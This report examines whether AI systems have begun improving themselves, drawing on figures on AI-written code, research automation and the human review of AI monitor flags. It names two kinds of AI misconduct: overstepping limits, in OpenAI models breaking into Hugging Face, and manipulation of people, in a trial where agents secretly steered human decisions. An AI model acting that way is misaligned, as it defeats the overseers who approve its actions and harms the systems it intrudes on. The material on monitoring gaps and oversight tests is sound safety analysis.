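| Doing the work | Nearly handed over: Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase |
| Reviewing the work | Largely handed over: AI monitors check most activity, and people see very little of it |
| Making the decisions | Least handed over: people set the broad direction and approve the most consequential steps |

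Figures that Anthropic has published for its most-used internal platform indicate how little of the platform's activity people see. AI monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, or about 100,000 a week, so the weekly total must be 50 million to 100 million. People review about 50 of those, or one in every one to two million.

If people read only a small share of the work, their control isn't necessarily weak, since almost all of the work may be harmless. How they choose what to read is a bigger concern. If they see only what the AI monitors flag, they can dismiss false alarms but can't catch anything the monitors miss. If the monitors miss 10% of serious problems, at least 10% will get through, however careful the human reviewers are.

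Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring this by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. Apollo Research has run such tests on the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

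They also want companies to report how long people take to review a problem and fix it. If people cleared 50 flags a week, an incident that produced 5,000 would take them 100 weeks. A company would presumably work faster in an emergency, but the example shows how a process could be nominally under human control while running for months without it.

The evidence that companies are handing decisions to AI is weaker. Between February and August 2026, the share of research that Claude "leads" at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26%. "Leads" here means that Claude does most of a task after a general request, but people supervise, correct and approve the results. The report's summary treats the rise as a sign that AI agents increasingly make high-level decisions, including those about safety and deployment, but the report itself says that people still make go/no-go decisions, such as whether to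 deploy a model.

Humans have clearly handed some smaller decisions to AI. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was choosing the overall direction. Pistillo and colleagues say the leading companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028. This seems to overstate the companies' plans, since OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher doesn't by itself require letting that researcher decide what to release.

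Still, companies are under pressure to hand over more of the process because waiting for people slows it down. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that wait, the same work would take a fifth of the time. As the rest of the process gets faster, each human approval will take up a larger share of the total time, and a company that drops an approval step can gain on one that keeps it.

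Giving humans final approval might not be enough to keep them in control. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned AI agents to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Measuring the agents' influence would require comparing this with how often people chose the same option without them. But if people usually accept what an AI system recommends, the system is effectively making the decision.

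The report suggests that companies disclose which decisions they reserve for people, how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals about those decisions, and every case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision itself. These disclosures would also serve as a rough test of the control condition. A company would pass if its list included stopping a training run and approving a successor, its staff rejected most of the flawed proposals, and no agent had made a reserved decision. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval of "certain decisions" as its agents take on more of the research, but it has not said which ones.

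## The claims of 2026 that the singularity has begun

In July 2026 the heads of two rival AI companies said that the singularity had arrived. Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "we're now, like, in the singularity" in a podcast episode released on 25 July. Musk's post came first, although some news reports describe him as agreeing with Altman. *AI singularity explained*, by Harsh Shivam, reproduces the dated post.

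Altman's remark appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he said that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch without taking it seriously, and that he expected it to be "hugely positive" for the world. He had been more careful in "The Gentle Singularity", a June 2025 essay that Shivam quotes. There he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI system that updates its own code completely autonomously.

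Two other leaders made weaker claims. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on 20 May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", and he called the progress of current AI agents a dress rehearsal. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said on 23 March that AGI had effectively arrived. The Week reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". Huang's two statements are consistent if AGI means only that machines have reached human level. Max More held a similar combination of views in 1998.

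None of the four gave a definition with his claim, so each meaning has to come from the context:

| Speaker | Claim | What "singularity" seems to mean | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, 23 March | AGI has effectively arrived | Something beyond AGI, and speculative | Parity |
| Hassabis, 20 May | We are in the foothills | A future event that today's agents rehearse | None met yet |
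| Musk, 22 July | We are in it | Machines that surpass people in many fields | Parity, in part |
| Altman, 25 July | We are in it | A period in which AI increasingly helps to build AI | Successor, in a weak form |

Musk's entry relies on a longer version of his statement, published in Srugim's Israeli news report *מאסק ואלטמן*. In it, he adds that AI is already superhuman in many fields. Chess computers were superhuman in one field decades ago, so superhuman ability in many fields still falls well short of parity with humans unless those fields include the abilities that ordinary thinking depends on.

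Journalists supplied the missing definitions themselves. ABC News explained Altman's singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, and The Week as the point at which people can no longer keep up with that improvement. Business Insider, as relayed by Vesti.bg's *„Чаках това през целия си живот“*, described AI that surpasses human intelligence and then advances at a pace people struggle to predict or control. A machine that designed a slightly better one under close supervision would meet only ABC's definition.

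### Replies to Altman

Shivam collects five people's answers to Business Insider, and only one agreed with Altman. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that neither he nor Altman believed the threshold had been met. (TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* credits Russell's reply to Forbes instead.) Altman had said in June that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. That forecast is good evidence against his claim if he meant that AI already builds its own successors, but not if he meant a gradual period that has only just started, as his essay suggests.

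Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". He is right under the threshold definition, because people could make rapid progress without any machine designing anything.

Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where someone who crosses the event horizon can never return but notices nothing special at that moment. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, which lack continual learning. The black hole comparison works for a singularity defined as a point of no return, since nobody can observe that a process has become irreversible. It works less well for one defined as a capability, because people could test whether a machine can design a better one, even if they did not notice when it first became able to.

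Ajay Agrawal, of the University of Toronto, objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and that their purposes come from the people who set their objectives. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group similarly told Forbes that a genuine singularity would include AI setting its own goals. The threshold definition does not require this, so designing a better machine still counts when a person asked for it.

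James Barrat, an author who has warned about AI for years, agreed with Altman, but he cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". The break-in would count against a singularity under the stricter definition, which requires control. It also has little to do with the successor condition because, as TechCentral notes, the agent that broke in neither chose its own goal nor built a successor.

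Gary Marcus said the executives shouldn't be taken seriously because "none of them has actually defined what they mean". That criticism is fair to the podcast remark and Musk's post, but a little unfair to the essay. Marcus himself used more than one definition. The Week quotes him as saying that the promised age of abundance hasn't come, that technological growth hasn't escaped human control, and that people could "perfectly well shut this stuff off". He added that greed was the main reason they don't. Being able to shut AI off is evidence against a singularity only if the singularity is defined by loss of control.

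TechCentral asked two South African experts whether the singularity had begun. Both accepted self-improvement as the measure, but they reached different conclusions. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at Bridge Capital, thought it had begun, because Claude would design and write the next version of Claude with human oversight "only at the edges". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, thought it had not. They disagree on a factual question, how much of the work people still do.

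### How the word fell out of use and came back

AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, says that writers have used "singularity" inconsistently and that the AI alignment community no longer uses the word much. The competing definitions it lists roughly match Yudkowsky's three schools.

Researchers replaced "the singularity" with narrower terms. "Intelligence explosion" refers to the loop in which machines build better machines. "Hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" describe how suddenly superintelligence arrives, whatever causes it. Somebody who says only that "the singularity" is coming could mean either the loop or the sudden arrival. The distinction is useful because each can happen without the other. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement by human researchers could produce a leap large enough to make the loop unnecessary, while Paul Christiano, an alignment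 researcher, expects a slow takeoff and still considers an intelligence explosion very likely.

Company leaders revived the word "singularity" without resolving its ambiguity, and the press followed. On 21 November, Fortune published *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of six views, for a package titled "Welcome to the Singularity". The contributors, who include Altman and Kurzweil, discuss whether AI can be good, whether people should merge their brains with it and whether it will become conscious. None of them defines the singularity in these extracts, and none of the three questions is about a machine building a better one.

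Critics suspect that the word "singularity" serves the companies' interests. Marcus accused Altman of "simply aping Elon". Riemer and Peter, as quoted by Srugim, argue that talk of an out-of-control agent shifts responsibility from poor engineering and management to the technology itself. In their view, a company benefits from describing its recent security failure as a historic moment. Altman also used the interview to criticise the "quite terrifying" visions of unnamed rivals, so his optimistic account of the singularity helped promote his own vision over theirs.

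ABC News points out that the stock market has come to rely heavily on AI spending, so there is also money at stake. This is a reason to check the claims carefully, but it doesn't show what Altman was thinking or make him wrong. Not everyone inside the companies shared his mood. In the same fortnight, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development, in case automated research began to compound faster than institutions could track. Their warning depends on the pace of automated research, which people can measure. Pistillo and colleagues report 1,386 signatures by November.

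### What counts as AI improving itself

Some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution by AI to better models, and others only for AI that improves models with full autonomy, as the Associated Press explains in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the agency that the looser kind has gone on for years, because developers used each generation of models to write code for the next. If that were enough for a singularity, it would have begun before the claims of 2026.

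Two scales describe the range between these extremes. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale from a group of researchers in China, whose preprint has not been peer-reviewed. People lead development at the lower levels, and AI takes over more of it at the higher ones. Anthropic uses six automation levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of the work, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At AL4, it "leads" and people supervise.

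Anthropic rated more than 90% of its own AI research and development at AL3 or above in August 2026, including the 26% that Claude led. Roughly two thirds was therefore at the collaborating level. No category it measured was at AL5. Sidley's description of human oversight "only at the edges" doesn't match these ratings, although the share that Claude led was rising quickly.

### How much of the work AI does

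AI's share is highest in writing code. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged by mid-2026, and more than 90% by November. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures how much faster research has become.

Kwa, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, has modelled why the two can differ. If researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportion, then cutting coding time to zero would only double the number of projects they could finish. If they then produce far more than twice the code, much of the extra probably goes into ideas that weren't worth coding before. Kwa warns that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

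OpenAI also counts hours. Its agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in mid-August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, and 5.7 by autumn. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October. For each researcher in the heaviest-using tenth, they cost $23,000 or more. This shows that researchers find the agents worth running, but the hours counted can include time spent on mistakes, even a full eight-hour workday.

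Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often agents finish a research task on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varies widely with the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
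|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

Some of these figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and a few rows are broad categories that may overlap with others. Agents did best at watching and explaining and worst at several kinds of building, though the definition requires a machine that can build a better one. The trend is also hard to interpret because researchers may give agents different tasks as the agents improve. If those tasks are harder, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress.

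In September OpenAI announced its best-known milestone, an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But at that time agents still needed human help with more than half of the jobs that take four to eight hours. The intern can evidently do some long tasks, but the human direction involved is extensive. Agents still rarely did high-level planning.

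In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep their coding agents for three months. As a rough estimate, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7 if 60% of a team with them gets as much done as the whole team without them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that their latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The lower figure seems more believable because a question about giving up colleagues probably makes people think harder than a quick poll does, though the two companies and their models differ.

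### Long tasks and good ideas

METR chooses the tasks on which it measures AI, so its results depend less on the companies. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a human expert would need. Shivam puts it at about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and about twelve hours for the best model of early 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or between seven and eight doublings in about two years.

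A twelve-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can be left alone for twelve hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes for 80%. METR thought the upper end of its estimate, more than 20 hours, was probably noise from limited data. Building a successor takes a team months, and a system that fails half of its day-long tasks would need somebody to notice the failures.

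Claude does much better when people define success in advance. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, its Mythos Preview model made training code run about 52 times as fast on average, compared with about four times for a skilled human. In another, Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety research and closed 97% of the gap between a weak result and the best available one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic concluded that the model's judgement about which goals to pursue still has large gaps.

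The company picked the problems and reported the results itself, but these results are the best evidence that a machine can find improvements its makers missed. Building a successor requires many such improvements. It also requires deciding which problems are worth solving, which researchers say people still do better than machines.

The Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's staff, people came up with most of the key ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers who work on safety and on post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one) credited people with all the main ideas and said models had helped carry them out. Those who work on pre-training, the earlier and larger stage, had developed some solutions together with OpenAI's coding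 agent, Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another still considered himself the better judge of which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

This is the most direct evidence about the successor condition, though it relies on the memory of people who have an interest in seeming important. In Rosenbloom's notation, GPT-6.2 Astra would be mostly artificial¹, with a small artificial² part.

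### An outside estimate of the pace

METR published its own assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, after about eleven weeks inside the company. It found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's benchmark index, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

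METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a good deal of uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of that increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without AI.

This doesn't mean Claude was developing Claude by itself. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's assistance, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised another conclusion, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

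Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic makes it more credible. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that a company report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and badly framed. METR also treated the Slack polls behind the figure of 12 as very weak evidence.

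The estimate also has problems. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. The result depends, too, on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 in the document accompanying Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased systems.

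OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The newer rate is about 17% higher, but the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may not match. Shorter gaps between releases are even weaker evidence of acceleration, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. Anthropic, for example, took 444 days to go from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 and averaged about 60 days between models in 2026.

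In a stock-market filing of 2 November, Anthropic said only that it might soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy and thought the company had already met that definition. Even if she is right, faster progress doesn't show that the loop sustains itself.

### What forecasters expect

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but said it had changed its mind several times and had no confidence in this conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The AI Futures Project titled its November forecast "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher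 is March 2028, and Altman predicted in 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030.

Others expect a much longer wait. Marcus doubts that later generations will call any single moment the singularity, and says that if there is such a moment, it won't come this decade. A survey of 2,778 AI specialists estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. However, that survey dates from 2023, and outperforming people at every task is much harder than matching the average human.

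Recent forecasting errors are a reason to take the early dates seriously. METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, and Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But analysts have measured a doubling only once, at one company and mostly from hidden evidence, so it is weak evidence for naming a year.

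### Whether any system meets the successor condition

By November 2026, no publicly known system had shown that it could make the design decisions that produce a better system. Neither the looser nor the stricter threshold definition was therefore known to be met, regardless of whether any system had reached human parity.

"Not known to be met" is weaker than "not met", because the condition concerns what a machine could do. Most of the figures describe ordinary work, in which people step in whenever that is quicker or safer. A direct test would give a model a developer's computers and code, forbid people to contribute ideas, and compare the result with the original. On the existing evidence, the separate parts of the condition look like this:

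| What the machine has to do | Best evidence | Who reported it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code | Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's merged code | Anthropic | Nearly met |
| Carry out research tasks unaided | 35% success on tasks of four to eight hours | OpenAI | Partly met |
| Find improvements towards a goal that people set | 97% of a performance gap closed, against 23% for two researchers | Anthropic | Met on selected problems |
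| Supply the key ideas for a new model | People supplied most of them; one researcher credits Codex with important ones | OpenAI staff | Not met, with early exceptions |
| Make the most important contributions to training alone | Not yet possible | METR, with key evidence redacted | Not met |
| Develop a complete, better successor without human design decisions | No measured category of research is fully autonomous | Anthropic | Not shown |
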